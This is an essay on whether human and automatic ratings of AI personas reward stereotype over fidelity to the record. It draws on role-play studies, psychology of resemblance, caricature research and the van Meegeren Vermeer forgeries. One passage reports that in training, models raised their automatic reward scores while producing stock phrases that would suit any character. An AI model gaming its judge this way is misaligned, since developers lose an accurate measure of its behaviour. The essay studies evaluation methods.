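# Stereotype and fidelity in human ratings of AI personas and values

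## What raters are asked to judge, and what a high rating can mean

Persona evaluation tests how well a language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text of its own) speaks or acts as a given person, character or type of person. For example, a developer tells a model to answer as Mohandas Gandhi and then asks, "A mob is attacking my neighbour's house. May I use force to stop it?" A rater, a person who scores or compares such outputs, reads the model's answer on a website for a small fee and gives it a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how much it sounds like Gandhi.

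That 5 could mean that the answer has fidelity, which means it agrees with what the record shows Gandhi said, believed or would have done. It could also mean that the answer fits a stereotype, a shared and simplified expectation of what Gandhi was like. The two are easy to confuse for moral exemplars, people widely admired for their character and taken as models of how to act, because almost everyone has some idea of how they sound but few have read them at length. Raters who haven't done that reading may reward the stereotype, but this is a hypothesis, and a high score could have other causes, such as good prose, the rater's own opinions or luck.

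### How a model takes on a persona

The easiest method is prompting, in which the developer writes an instruction ahead of the question. The instruction may be as short as a name or as long as a biography with pages of sample speech. A famous name alone can affect the answers, because the model's training text already included a good deal about the person or character. To measure this effect, Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the names of fictional characters in the prompt with a placeholder, left the rest of each profile unchanged, and had an automatic scorer grade the answers for consistency with the character. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's average fell from 2.88 to 2.79, Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by about 0.02, and Llama 3.1's hardly changed. These effects are small, but whatever a famous name adds comes from what people have written about its owner,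 including the popular image.

Developers can also add retrieval, in which software searches the person's writings for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. They can go further with fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the person's own writings, or on questions and answers in that person's voice, so that the manner becomes part of the model. According to Peng and Chen, even small models can pick up a character's style this way, but the skill transfers poorly to other characters.

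In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built imitations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Fine-tuning mostly reproduced the volunteer's brevity and informal phrasing, while retrieval was better at reproducing opinions and preferences. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model replied briefly in the volunteer's style but named only genres. The model with retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings*, but in generic phrasing. A system can therefore sound like a person without expressing that person's views, or the reverse, because of how its developer built it.

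### How researchers put the question

A rater using a rating scale sees one answer and gives it a number. There is no correct number, so each rater has to supply the standard, and two raters with different ideas of Gandhi will judge the same answer by different standards.

In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two imitations and says which is better. The rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means, and the choices produce a ranking of models. But they don't show whether the winner is any good, since both imitations may be caricatures.

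Identification tasks differ in having a right answer. The researcher mixes a genuine reply with false ones, called foils, and counts how often raters pick the genuine one. Guo and colleagues asked people to rank the volunteer's own reply alongside replies from five systems imitating the volunteer. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), an interrogator chats live with a target and an impersonator at the same time, on a set topic such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and then says which is the target. In the rounds between people, interrogators described three kinds of cues, or features of the text that suggest who wrote it: habits of style, signs of personality and biographical facts.

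An identification task needs the person's genuine replies to the questions the AI persona answers. Researchers can collect these replies from a private volunteer, but for Gandhi they can use only questions that somebody asked him before he died in 1948.

### Who the raters are

An expert rater has tested or documented knowledge of the person, tradition or craft in question. A non-expert rater lacks such knowledge and typically comes from an online panel. Much role-play research from 2026 uses a handful of educated people who don't quite fit either category, since the researchers only assume that they know the characters.

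Zhu (2026), in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, came closest to recruiting raters for their knowledge of the characters. Five university students scored 450 rewritten sentences, and each had to be familiar with at least one of the target characters. The training set had eight characters, so a student could meet the requirement and still know nothing about most of them. Zhu calls the students' familiarity "demonstrated" but does not describe a test of it.

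Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, hired five PhD candidates at $15 an hour to judge which of two performances better embodied a character. The raters' qualification was familiarity with "role-playing tasks", which is knowledge of the research area. A rater could have that knowledge without having read the novel a character comes from.

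In *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators scored long conversations with 100 personas, 29% of them celebrities. The researchers trained the annotators on the scoring criteria, but the protocol has no step that checks what the annotators knew about the celebrities. The annotators agreed well on which models were better, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This agreement shows that they applied a common standard, but it doesn't show where that standard came from, since three people with the same popular image of a film star would also agree.

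Other studies have raters read the source material first. The three annotators in *ANIMASK* (2026), who also wrote the paper, read each source story before judging a model's replay of it. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), raters read the posting history of each of ten Reddit users, then chose which of two replies that user had more likely written. Guo and colleagues instead used seven friends of at least three years, and Wellyanto and colleagues used people who knew one another and rated their own closeness. None of these studies tested the raters' knowledge either, but each gives a reason to think they had some.

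### Five readings of a high score

Suppose that the Gandhi rater gives a 5 to each of five invented answers to the question about the mob.

A Gandhi persona might say, "Go and stand unarmed between them and the door, and be ready to die there. If you cannot do that, and the only choice left is to fight or to run away, then fight." A 5 for this answer can reflect fidelity, because Gandhi wrote in 1920 that he would advise violence where the only choice was between cowardice and violence. He also recalled telling his eldest son that it would have been the son's duty to defend him by force. A rater who knows this will recognise the position, but one who knows Gandhi only as the apostle of non-violence may well mark the answer down.

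An AI persona of Gandhi might say, "My child, violence is never the answer. Meet their hatred with love, and be the change you wish to see in the world." This answer illustrates stereotype-matching, in which an answer scores well because it fits the rater's expectation, whether or not it fits the historical record. The closing slogan is widely attributed to Gandhi, but researchers have not traced it to his writings.

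Zhu's study contains a likely example of familiar words swaying raters. One system, GLM-4.7, worked from a list of each character's typical words and used them heavily. When it had to restate, in the voice of the game character Zhongli, a plain remark about having no weekend plans beyond training, it added the power of rock, the study of alchemy and a contract with the land of Liyue. The student raters had been warned against forced catchphrases, but they still gave GLM-4.7 the highest average for sounding like something the character would naturally say, 3.02 against 2.83 for Zhu's own model. Zhu attributes this to the familiar words. That may be right, but the gap is small, GLM-4.7 is far larger and may simply write better, and Zhu, who built the lower-scoring model, has an interest in this explanation.

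Suppose an AI imitating Gandhi says, "Use as much force as the danger calls for and no more, and send someone for the police." A rater who believes in proportionate self-defence may find this wise, believe Gandhi was wise, and conclude that he would have said it. That rater may then score the answer highly, while a pacifist would give it a 2. The first rater is projecting, which means attributing their own views to the person being imitated. Psychologists have studied projection in judgments about other admired figures.

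"Several duties meet in this painful situation. You owe your neighbour protection, you owe the attackers a chance to turn back, and you owe yourself a clear conscience. Begin with the gentlest step that could work, and go further only when it has failed." Nothing in this answer is specific to Gandhi, and it would suit Marcus Aurelius or a school counsellor equally well. It earns a 5 because it is fluent, coherent and complete, qualities that raise a rating whoever the model is imitating.

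Some studies combine character fidelity and writing quality in one score. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) had three annotators give each sample a single mark for character fidelity and dialogue quality. Moral characters scored higher than immoral ones, by 3.19 to 2.69 for one model and 3.63 to 3.39 for another in multi-character scenes. Jun, Choi and colleagues argue that models play villains badly because developers train them to behave well. As evidence, they report that the gap between moral and immoral characters on an automatic score grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points after a round of training on preference data (records of which outputs raters or automatic judges preferred). The human marks support the argument less than they seem to, because annotators who find kind characters more pleasant to read would produce the same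 pattern, and a combined mark cannot distinguish the two explanations.

A rater might give "One must do what is right, even at such an hour" a 5 on Monday and a 3 on Tuesday, because the line contains so little to judge. Chance matters most when each answer gets few ratings, and Jun and colleagues had one annotator per sample. Zhu measured agreement among the five students with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and got values between 0.55 and 0.61. An advantage of identification tasks is that the guessing rate is known. In the experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, friends and coworkers of one of the researchers picked that researcher over an imitating model in 13 of 20 rounds. Guessing would give 10 on average, and 13 is too close to that to count as evidence that they could tell the two apart.

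Ratings in practice mix these considerations, and even a strong result can leave unclear how much each one contributed. Guo and colleagues repeated their ranking with five strangers who knew only the volunteer's education, work history and demographic details. The friends most often ranked the genuine replies first, but the strangers preferred one of the imitations by a wide margin. When asked to choose between big and small cities, the volunteer flatly chose big ones, while that imitation's reply leaned towards big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. Strangers might favour such replies because they fit a stereotype suggested by the profile, or because they read as more considered. The rankings alone do not distinguish between these explanations, and they concern a single volunteer.

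### Three layers of fidelity

Fidelity is itself several things, and the evidence for each is of a different quality.

The outermost layer is wording: vocabulary, sentence length and turns of phrase. It can be checked against the person's own texts, much of it by software. Authorship verification compares measurable habits, such as how often a writer uses common small words, to estimate whether two texts have the same author. Earlier work reviewed in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) suggests that models given simple prompts and a little sample text have trouble closely reproducing an individual style and often fail to get past such systems, although some models do better than others and some authors are easier to copy. Automatic measures of style can also favor caricature. In Zhu's study, the system that overused typical words got the highest raw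 style score from the software, 0.958 out of 1, but drifted furthest from the meaning of the sentences it had to restate. Gandhi's style is harder to judge because he wrote in Gujarati and Hindi as well as English, so part of what English readers know as his voice is the work of translators.

The level beneath wording is stated positions, the views the person expressed on particular questions. Gandhi left an ample record of his, with collected works that fill about a hundred volumes of articles, letters and speeches. A checker looks for both the relevant passage and its date, because Gandhi changed his mind. In 1918 he toured a district of Gujarat urging men to enlist in the British Indian Army, so a model that has him refuse all part in war is unfaithful to the Gandhi of that year.

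With living people, researchers can hold back some of a person's answers and test whether the imitation reproduces them. The results so far are modest. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies of "digital twins", models that imitate a particular person from that person's data, here more than 500 survey answers each. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with those of the people they imitated at only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The twins did only slightly better than a model with no information about the individual. A model may reproduce a group's typical answers without reproducing those of a particular person.

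The deepest layer is reasoning about questions the person never faced. Someone might ask the Gandhi persona whether parents should edit the genes of an embryo. No passage in Gandhi's writings settles this, so a rater can't check the answer directly. A reader of Gandhi can ask whether the answer starts from premises he used elsewhere and gives them the weight he gave them in cases he did decide. This evidence is indirect, and two scholars who had read the same hundred volumes could reach opposite verdicts. People who consult an admired figure about present-day dilemmas mostly ask questions of this sort, so a rating of 5 is hardest to check where users most depend on it.

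### What the ratings are used for

The confusion matters because researchers use ratings to choose between models. Xu and colleagues cite win rates of 55% to 60% over rival training methods as confirmation that their method improves the portrayal of characters, and a developer picking a model for a product would look at similar numbers.

Ratings also shape the models. Zhang and colleagues used a small set of human-scored conversations to set the weights of an automatic judge, then used its scores as the reward in training. The training could pass on whatever their annotators had favoured, whether knowledge of the character or a pleasant manner. An automatic judge also adds its own errors. Xu and colleagues found that rewards rose during training while their models kept producing stock gestures and phrases that would have suited almost any character. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the version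 of the model with the best automatic score beat its sibling by 4.46 to 4.28, but people rated the two about the same, at 3.35 and 3.37.

The same questions arise for values evaluation, which tests whether a model's answers show the moral qualities or commitments it is meant to have. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared personas for a moral assistant, and a "Virtue Exemplar" received the highest score for overall suitability. That persona is not based on a historical person, so its score cannot measure fidelity to one. The score may reflect real moral skill or people's expectations of how virtue sounds.

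AI developers now write down the character they want their general-purpose models to have, and they need a way to test whether a model has it. Where the description states a position, a tester can compare the model's answer with it, as they would with a historical record. But the description covers few of the situations that users will bring to the model. For the rest, the tester has to infer what the character would say, much like a reader wondering what Gandhi would have thought of gene editing.

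## Why a judge without knowledge falls back on the expected

Someone who has never read a page of Gandhi can still have a firm idea of how he sounded. The argument that such a rater will reward stereotype over fidelity has five steps:

1. The rater doesn't know the record of what the person said and did.
2. The rater does have an expectation of the person, and scores answers by it.
3. The expectation gives too much weight to whatever sets the person apart from other people.
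4. An imitator, whether a human being or a language model, can learn the same expectation.
5. An imitation can therefore score higher than the person's own words.

The conclusion follows only as a possibility, and how often it holds depends on how well the premises describe real raters. Research on AI personas has mostly left open whether raters lack the record. Someone on an online panel may have read two biographies of Gandhi, or may look him up. Psychologists and economists have studied much more closely what people do with an expectation once they have one, usually in experiments unrelated to imitation.

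### Judging by resemblance

In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles their picture of the typical case. They called this shortcut the representativeness heuristic.

To test this, Kahneman and Tversky wrote a character sketch of a student called Tom W. for *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). Tom is intelligent but not creative, likes everything tidy, writes dull prose with occasional corny puns and science-fiction ideas, and has little sympathy for other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A second group, 114 graduate students in psychology, were told that a psychologist had written the sketch from personality tests when Tom was in high school, and ranked the fields by how likely he was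 to be studying each one now. A third group of 69 people, who did not see the sketch, estimated the share of graduate students in each field.

The likelihood ranking was almost the same as the similarity ranking, with a correlation of 0.97. The likelihood ranking had a correlation of −0.65 with the estimated size of the fields, so people tended to place Tom in the smaller ones. More than 95% of the psychology students thought he was likelier to study computer science than humanities or education, although humanities and education were estimated to have 20% of all students and computer science only 7%. The students made these predictions despite having little trust in the sketch. Their median estimate was that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23% of the time.

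Tom's judges went wrong because they answered a question about likelihood by judging resemblance. A persona rater doesn't have to make that mistake, since "How much does this sound like Gandhi?" is already a question about resemblance. The difficulty is that only a rater who has read Gandhi can compare the answer with passages from his writing, while other raters have only their impression of him.

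People don't always judge by stereotype. When Kahneman and Tversky also asked about a student called Don and told participants nothing about his character, the likelihood rankings followed the sizes of the fields fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74. In another experiment, participants read sketches supposedly drawn at random from a file of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or from one of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. If the correct probability that a sketch describes an engineer is 50% with the first file, it is 84% with the second, but the average estimate rose only from 50% to 55%.

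Later researchers found that people neglect the mix of professions much less when they see the random draw or carry it out themselves (*When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, 2023). Some psychologists also suspect that participants and experimenters understand the task differently. The influence of resemblance therefore depends partly on how a researcher sets up the question. The usual persona question does little to weaken it, because the rater's only relevant information is an answer and a name.

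Most raters have almost no picture of some exemplars. Few people outside Quaker circles have heard of John Woolman, who campaigned against slavery in colonial America. A rater who doesn't know him would have to judge an AI Woolman against a type, perhaps the kindly old preacher, or else score the prose.

### How the picture becomes exaggerated

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016), an economics paper, models why expectations about groups are often inaccurate, not just vague. For example, people think of Florida's residents as elderly. Only about 17% of them are, and the largest age group is 19 to 44, as in the country as a whole. But over-65s are the age group whose share of the population differs most from that in the rest of the United States, so they come to mind first. For the same reason, people think of the Irish as red-haired, although only 10% are.

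In one version of the model, a person works out the share of a group that has some trait as follows:

believed share = true share × (share in the group ÷ share elsewhere)^θ, rescaled so that all the believed shares sum to one

The exponent θ (theta) measures how strongly distinctiveness distorts belief. When θ is zero, the ratio has no effect and the belief is accurate. As θ grows, the belief gives more weight to traits that are more common in the group than elsewhere, and less to the rest.

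The same arithmetic can describe a person's answers. Suppose a moral exemplar's real answers are 15% peace aphorisms, 50% practical instruction and 35% uncomfortable demands, and other advisers hardly ever give aphorisms. The numbers are invented, and θ is 1.

| Kind of answer | Exemplar's real share | Other advisers' share | Ratio | Real share × ratio | Believed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
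| Peace aphorism | 15% | 1% | 15 | 2.25 | 75% |
| Practical instruction | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 0.42 | 14% |
| Uncomfortable demand | 35% | 39% | 0.90 | 0.31 | 11% |

The rater expects an aphorism in three out of four answers, but the exemplar gave one in only about one out of seven. The rater expects demands in about a tenth of answers, though they make up over a third of what the exemplar said. With θ at 0.5 the distortion is milder, and the rater expects about 42% aphorisms, 33% instruction and 24% demands.

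The result also depends on whom the rater compares the exemplar with. If the other advisers are spiritual teachers, whose answers are 30% aphorisms, 30% instruction and 40% demands, the rater believes the same exemplar's answers are 6% aphorisms, 69% instruction and 25% demands. This rater expects a brisk, practical person and would rate aphorisms lower. Bordalo and colleagues make the same point about the Irish, whom people might picture as red-haired when comparing them with other Europeans but as Catholic when comparing them with the Scots.

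They used cartoon children to test this dependence on comparison. In one experiment, 301 participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. Some participants saw boys with the same mix of colours. Others saw boys in purple and blue, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. The share of participants who mistook the rarer colour in a group for the more common one rose from 35% to 46%, although the girls' shirts were identical in both conditions. The effect was modest and not perfectly consistent. Designs of this kind gave the predicted result in five of six samples, and designs that used ordered quantities did so in three of five.

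Survey data on American politics give firmer evidence of the same pattern. Bordalo and colleagues compared what liberals and conservatives thought with what people believed the two sides thought. People overestimated the gap between the two sides in 109 of 111 comparisons. One of the moral questions asked how much it matters, in judging right and wrong, whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person. Conservatives' average rating was 4.21 on a six-point scale, but people guessed 3.15.

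The distortion in these surveys was moderate. The data fitted best when the economists assumed that people forget only the least distinctive positions, rather than that they remember only the most distinctive ones. The 75% in the table therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of what anyone believes about Gandhi.

Another difficulty in applying the model to a persona rater is that somebody has to sort the answers into kinds, and the model doesn't explain which kinds come to mind when a question is open-ended. If "uncomfortable demands" had a subcategory for "stand unarmed in front of the mob and be ready to die", such answers would be more distinctive than any aphorism. The formula would exaggerate them too, and a rater could then have a stereotype of Gandhi as a fanatic.

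The other, more basic difficulty is that Bordalo and colleagues assume people have the full distribution in memory and recall it unevenly, whereas someone who has never read Gandhi has no distribution to recall. For that rater, the exaggeration must happen earlier. Readers pick out the lines that sound least like anybody else, teachers and film-makers repeat them, and those become the lines the public knows. Repetition would strengthen the effect, since people also recall more easily what they have encountered often. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge this influence but leave it out of their main model. This account of how popular images form is plausible, but neither the T-shirts nor the surveys test it.

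### When a good cue turns bad

An expectation can be exaggerated and still useful. Suppose the exemplar in the table and an ordinary adviser are equally likely to have written an answer, and it turns out to be a peace aphorism. The exemplar writes these 15% of the time and the adviser 1%, so the probability that the exemplar wrote it is 15 ÷ (15 + 1), or 94%. A rater who knows nothing else about the exemplar has good reason to use that cue.

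If we replace the ordinary adviser with an imitator who has learned what people expect and writes aphorisms 80% of the time, the probability that the exemplar wrote the same sentence is only 15 ÷ (15 + 80), or 16%. An aphorism becomes evidence against the exemplar if the imitator uses aphorisms more often than the exemplar does, here more than 15% of the time.

The reversal carries over to pairwise choices. A rater who always picks the aphorism as the more authentic answer, and guesses when both answers are aphorisms or neither is, picks the exemplar over the ordinary adviser 57% of the time. The same rater picks the imitator over the exemplar 82.5% of the time, because the imitator's answer is the only aphorism in 68% of pairs, the exemplar's is the only one in 3%, and the rater guesses on the rest.

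A suspicious rater might try to correct for this by treating aphorisms as a sign of imitation, but that works only if the rater knows how often the exemplar really used them. Suppose a rater reasons perfectly, holds the beliefs in the table's last column and knows the imitator's habits, which are 80% aphorisms, 12% instruction and 8% demands. This rater would put the probability that a response came from the exemplar at 48% for an aphorism, 54% for practical instruction and 58% for a demand. The rater can barely tell the two apart, because the imitator's habits are close to what the rater expects of the exemplar. Reading a few dozen pages of the exemplar's letters would help more than better reasoning.

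Whether language models imitate in this way is a separate question. Their training text certainly contains the popular image. Forgers have long worked to their buyers' expectations, and the student raters in Zhu's experiment may have rewarded a model for overusing a character's typical words. But Peng and Chen found that a character's name added little to the quality of a performance, and a developer can give a model the person's actual writings to work from. An imitator doesn't have to copy what people expect, though tuning a model on the scores of uninformed raters would reward it for doing so.

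### Caricatures and likenesses

Research on faces has come close to testing whether an exaggerated copy can beat an accurate one. *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures* (Rhodes, Brennan and Carey, 1987) used a computer program that traced a photograph as 37 lines and compared the tracing with an average face. The program made caricatures by enlarging every difference between the two by a fixed percentage, and anti-caricatures by shrinking the differences, which made the face more ordinary.

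Twenty psychology graduate students then tried to name drawings of people in their own department. They took 3.2 seconds on average for caricatures with 50% exaggeration, 6.4 seconds for accurate drawings and 12.3 seconds for anti-caricatures. But they weren't more accurate with caricatures. They named 33% of them correctly, against 38% of the accurate drawings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they chose the best likeness from seven versions of a face, their choices averaged 16% exaggeration, a level that none of the drawings they saw had. In the ratings, the accurate drawing and the version with 25% exaggeration tied for the highest score.

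These students knew the people in the drawings. Rhodes and colleagues also recruited 20 undergraduates who did not know them, and showed them photographs for comparison, either alongside the drawings or for a minute beforehand. The undergraduates rated the accurate drawings highest and the caricatures lowest. Rhodes and colleagues concluded that the advantage of caricature depends on some familiarity with the face.

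This counts against the claim that ignorance makes people favour the exaggerated version. The people with knowledge accepted a caricature, while the strangers preferred accuracy once they had a photograph to go by. But a typical persona rater has a popular image in mind and no photograph, so the strangers' results support only the narrower claim that people can judge fidelity to someone they don't know if they are given a record of that person.

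The amount of exaggeration matters as well. The exemplar in the table uses aphorisms 14 percentage points more often than other advisers. Enlarging that difference by 16%, as in the preferred drawings, would give an imitator who uses them about 17% of the time. An imitator who used them 80% of the time would be far outside the range the students saw. Faces and answers differ in too many ways for this to be a prediction, but the drawings don't support the idea that more exaggeration is always better.

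Later experiments with photographs have mostly failed to find that exaggeration helps people recognise familiar faces. In *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions* (Itz, Schweinberger and Kaufmann, 2016), 31 people decided as fast as they could whether faces were familiar. They recognised between 89% and 92% of the famous faces, at about the same speed, whether the image was accurate or exaggerated by as much as 45%. The only benefit of exaggerating a face's shape was that participants became slightly better at telling that a stranger's face was unfamiliar. In earlier studies that the paper reviews, people judging photographs chose the accurate image, or one a little more ordinary than the real face, as the best likeness.

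Bülthoff and Zhao (2019), in *Personally familiar faces*, scanned the heads of colleagues at a research institute and made ten altered versions of each. Other colleagues then had to find the true face among the eleven. They were very good at this when the altered versions changed what was individual about the face, but less sensitive to versions that made it look more masculine or feminine, or shifted it towards another race. Even people who saw someone at work every day remembered the features related to that person's sex and race less precisely than the individual ones.

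*fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* (2023) cites studies in which exaggeration improved recognition of photographs as well as drawings, and one in which it made artificial neural networks more accurate. Itz and colleagues take from earlier researchers the idea that exaggeration helps when other information is missing, which could reconcile the conflicting results. A line drawing has no colour or shading, and one of the few advantages for photographic caricatures appeared when viewers saw each face for only 33 milliseconds. A three-sentence answer read in a hurry may also give a rater too little information. If so, raters should rely less on the stereotype when samples are longer, but this would have to be tested with text.

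### A slogan that Gandhi didn't write

Something similar happens in ordinary life with misattributed quotations. "Be the change you wish to see in the world" appears under Gandhi's name on posters and bumper stickers. *Gandhi-Attributed Quote* (O'Toole, 2017) announced the results of a search for its origin by Quote Investigator, a website that traces famous sayings. Check Your Fact's *Did Gandhi Say, ‘You Must Be The Change You Wish To See In The World’?* (2019) reports that the earliest close match is in a chapter by the educator Arleen Lorrance in a 1974 book for teachers and parents, published 26 years after Gandhi's death.

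In a newspaper article excerpted in Waging Nonviolence's *Spare the quotations* (2011), the writer Brian Morton said that the line at first "does sound like something Gandhi would have said", but after a little thought sounds more like a bumper sticker. The first reaction is a judgment of resemblance, and a rater who spends twenty seconds on an answer may not get past it.

The slogan is still close to Gandhi's thinking. In 1913 he wrote that if we could change ourselves, the tendencies in the world would also change, and that the world's attitude towards a man shifts as his own nature does. An expert consulted by Check Your Fact called the slogan's sentiment Gandhian. A rater who gave it a 5 would be roughly right about Gandhi's position, though wrong about his wording. The slogan is only an instruction, so it leaves out his reasoning about how one change brings about another.

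The case is weak evidence for the wider argument. Most people who attribute the line to Gandhi have probably read somewhere that he said it, so they are remembering a false record rather than judging by what they expect him to say. Plenty of invented quotations that sounded just as much like him may have failed to spread, and nobody collects those. Raters may also like such lines because they are familiar, a tendency that researchers on preference data call typicality bias. This could raise a slogan's score regardless of whose name was on it.

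### How much truth the expectation holds

The main objection to this argument is that stereotypes are often about right, as with the belief that the Dutch are tall, and that it is sensible to use them when you have no better information. Economists have long treated stereotypes as rational estimates, in which people judge an individual by the true average of the group. Bordalo and colleagues reject this account as a general theory, but they report that many studies have found roughly accurate beliefs about race and gender, while beliefs about age and politics are more often exaggerated. They quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary of the research, that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

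Their model supports part of the objection. It predicts that when two groups differ consistently in one direction, people get the direction right and misjudge only the size of the difference. The rater in the table is correct that the exemplar uses more peace aphorisms than other people do, which is enough to reject a persona that never uses them. Someone who knows Gandhi only for non-violence can still mark down a model that has him cheer on the mob. An uninformed rater's scores are therefore informative about fidelity when the imitations are clumsy.

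Stereotypes are much less useful to a rater once every candidate has the obvious traits, as is usual when researchers compare good models. Suppose the exemplar writes aphorisms 15% of the time, one model of it does so 20% of the time, and another 80%. The first model is much closer to the exemplar. Both show the trait and differ only in how often, which is what the stereotype gets wrong. A rater who treats an aphorism as the sign of the exemplar, and guesses when both responses or neither contain one, will choose the second model in 80% of comparisons.

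## What forgeries show about expert and public expectations

A forger has to match what people expect of a famous person's work. If the forgery is later exposed, anyone can compare what the judges expected with the person's real work. The best-known cases fit poorly with the idea that ignorance leads people to reward stereotype, because the judges included some of the most learned scholars of their day.

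### The Vermeer that scholars were waiting for

Scholars accept only thirty-odd paintings as the work of Johannes Vermeer (1632–1675), a painter from the Dutch city of Delft. According to The New York Review of Books, old documents mention at most ten more. The typical Vermeer shows one or two people in a quiet, sunlit room. *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*, a biblical scene now in Edinburgh, looks nothing like a typical Vermeer, but scholars accept its signature as genuine.

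In the 1930s scholars had definite ideas about what else Vermeer might have painted. Richardson (1950) recalled in *The Van Meegeren affair* that they were convinced he had made a series of pictures for the meeting place of a secret religious society. They also theorized that he had travelled to Italy and learned from Caravaggio, who painted biblical scenes in strong light and shadow. Abraham Bredius, the leading authority on Dutch painting, was looking for the influence of Catholicism and Caravaggio in the early works he supposed were lost, according to caa.reviews. These ideas were reasonable, though nobody had found the pictures. Vermeer married a Catholic and probably converted, and the Edinburgh picture showed that he had painted at least one scene from the Bible.

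Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who resented critics' indifference to his own work, set out to forge a Vermeer. According to the website Essential Vermeer, he first tried domestic interiors, Vermeer's usual subject, but gave them up. Experts could have compared a forged interior with real ones in museums, but they had almost nothing to compare with an early religious Vermeer, and they would expect a young painter's work to be less accomplished. Van Meegeren chose the supper at Emmaus, when two disciples recognise the risen Christ as he blesses the bread, and based his composition on one by Caravaggio.

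Van Meegeren also had to make his materials seem old. Oil paint takes about fifty years to harden fully, so he mixed his pigments with Bakelite, an early plastic, and baked the canvas. He painted over a real seventeenth-century picture, having removed most of it with pumice and water but kept its network of cracks. Then he rolled the canvas round a cylinder to make more cracks and filled them with ink that looked like dirt.

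In 1937 a lawyer took the forged picture to Bredius and said it belonged to a Dutch family's estate. Bredius, by then in his eighties, announced in the *Burlington Magazine* that he was inclined to call it Vermeer's masterpiece, "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". He was looking for an unknown side of Vermeer, so he had reason to expect a difference that might otherwise have worried him. He added that no other picture by Vermeer had such sentiment or so deep an understanding of the Bible story.

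The Museum Boijmans in Rotterdam bought the forged Vermeer for 520,000 guilders before the Rijksmuseum could. CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting* recounts that people compared its importance to that of Rembrandt's *Night Watch*.

Bredius had once owned a painting that could have made him hesitate, Vermeer's *Allegory of Faith*, an openly Catholic picture in the theatrical baroque style, and had lent it to the Boijmans. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books finds it amazing that Bredius and Dirk Hannema, the museum's director, had forgotten what Vermeer's religious art looked like. They may have remembered, though, because *Allegory of Faith* is a late work, and anyone who believed in an early Italian phase could attribute its difference from the forgery to its later date.

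A few people had doubts. The art dealers Duveen judged the *Emmaus* a fake, although caa.reviews notes that other false Vermeers had fooled the firm a decade earlier. The museum curator Willy Auping saw a later van Meegeren, *The Washing of the Feet*, and wrote in his diary that it was "just bad and crude" and could not possibly be by Vermeer. But no expert disagreed with Bredius in print. Richardson's explanation is that the *Emmaus* was very good for a fake, that Bredius's authority was beyond question, and that the picture gave scholars "an opportunity to prove a pet theory."

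### The confession and the laboratory

In May 1945 investigators in the newly liberated Netherlands traced a "Vermeer" in Hermann Göring's collection back to van Meegeren. They arrested him for collaboration because he had apparently sold a national treasure to a Nazi leader. Some weeks later he said he had painted it himself, along with the *Emmaus*, four more supposed Vermeers and two pictures attributed to Pieter de Hooch.

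Many experts did not believe van Meegeren. *Bamboozling Ourselves* (Morris, 2009) reproduces a newspaper report from that July in which the director of the Rotterdam museum called the prisoner a fantasist with a grudge against museums. A restorer who had recently worked on the *Emmaus* said that if it was a forgery, the painter was "a genius in that particular line". To prove his claim, van Meegeren painted one more biblical scene under guard.

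The court also appointed a committee under the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans, which X-rayed the suspect pictures. RKD's *Forgeries of Vermeer paintings* describes the results. In a genuine old painting, the cracks on the surface match those in the X-ray image, but the suspect pictures had many more cracks on the surface than in the X-ray. The X-ray of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* also shows a sharp contrast between the light and dark parts of the face, while X-rays of similar faces in the suspect pictures show little. One of these was the head of Saint John in a *Last Supper*, which van Meegeren had modelled on Vermeer's girl. He had copied her visible appearance but overlooked the contrast that shows up in an X-ray.

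The chemical tests detected a synthetic resin that didn't exist in Vermeer's time, and the police had found a bottle of the ingredient in van Meegeren's studio. *The source of infamous forger Van Meegeren's secret supplies exposed* (Bailey, 2010) adds that the picture sold to Göring contained modern cobalt blue, while the *Emmaus* had the natural ultramarine Vermeer would have used. In November 1947 the court sentenced van Meegeren to a year in prison, and he died the next month.

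Some people still believed the pictures were genuine. Hannema was one of a small group who campaigned for them long after the confession, and the Belgian dealer Jean Decoen took Coremans to court over his book on the fakes, according to KVCV, a Belgian chemical society.

### Why the fakes look wrong now

Visitors today find it hard to see how anyone could have taken the *Emmaus* for a Vermeer. In *On forgeries* (1942), Max Friedländer, a German connoisseur of early Netherlandish painting, explained this kind of reaction by arguing that each generation sees the old masters with its own eyes. A forger of the 1870s imitates what people then admired in Donatello. The buyers share the forger's view, so neither notices what is modern in the work. By 1930 people admire Donatello for other things, and the imitation looks like a product of the 1870s. Friedländer expected later generations to laugh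 at his own generation's mistakes too.

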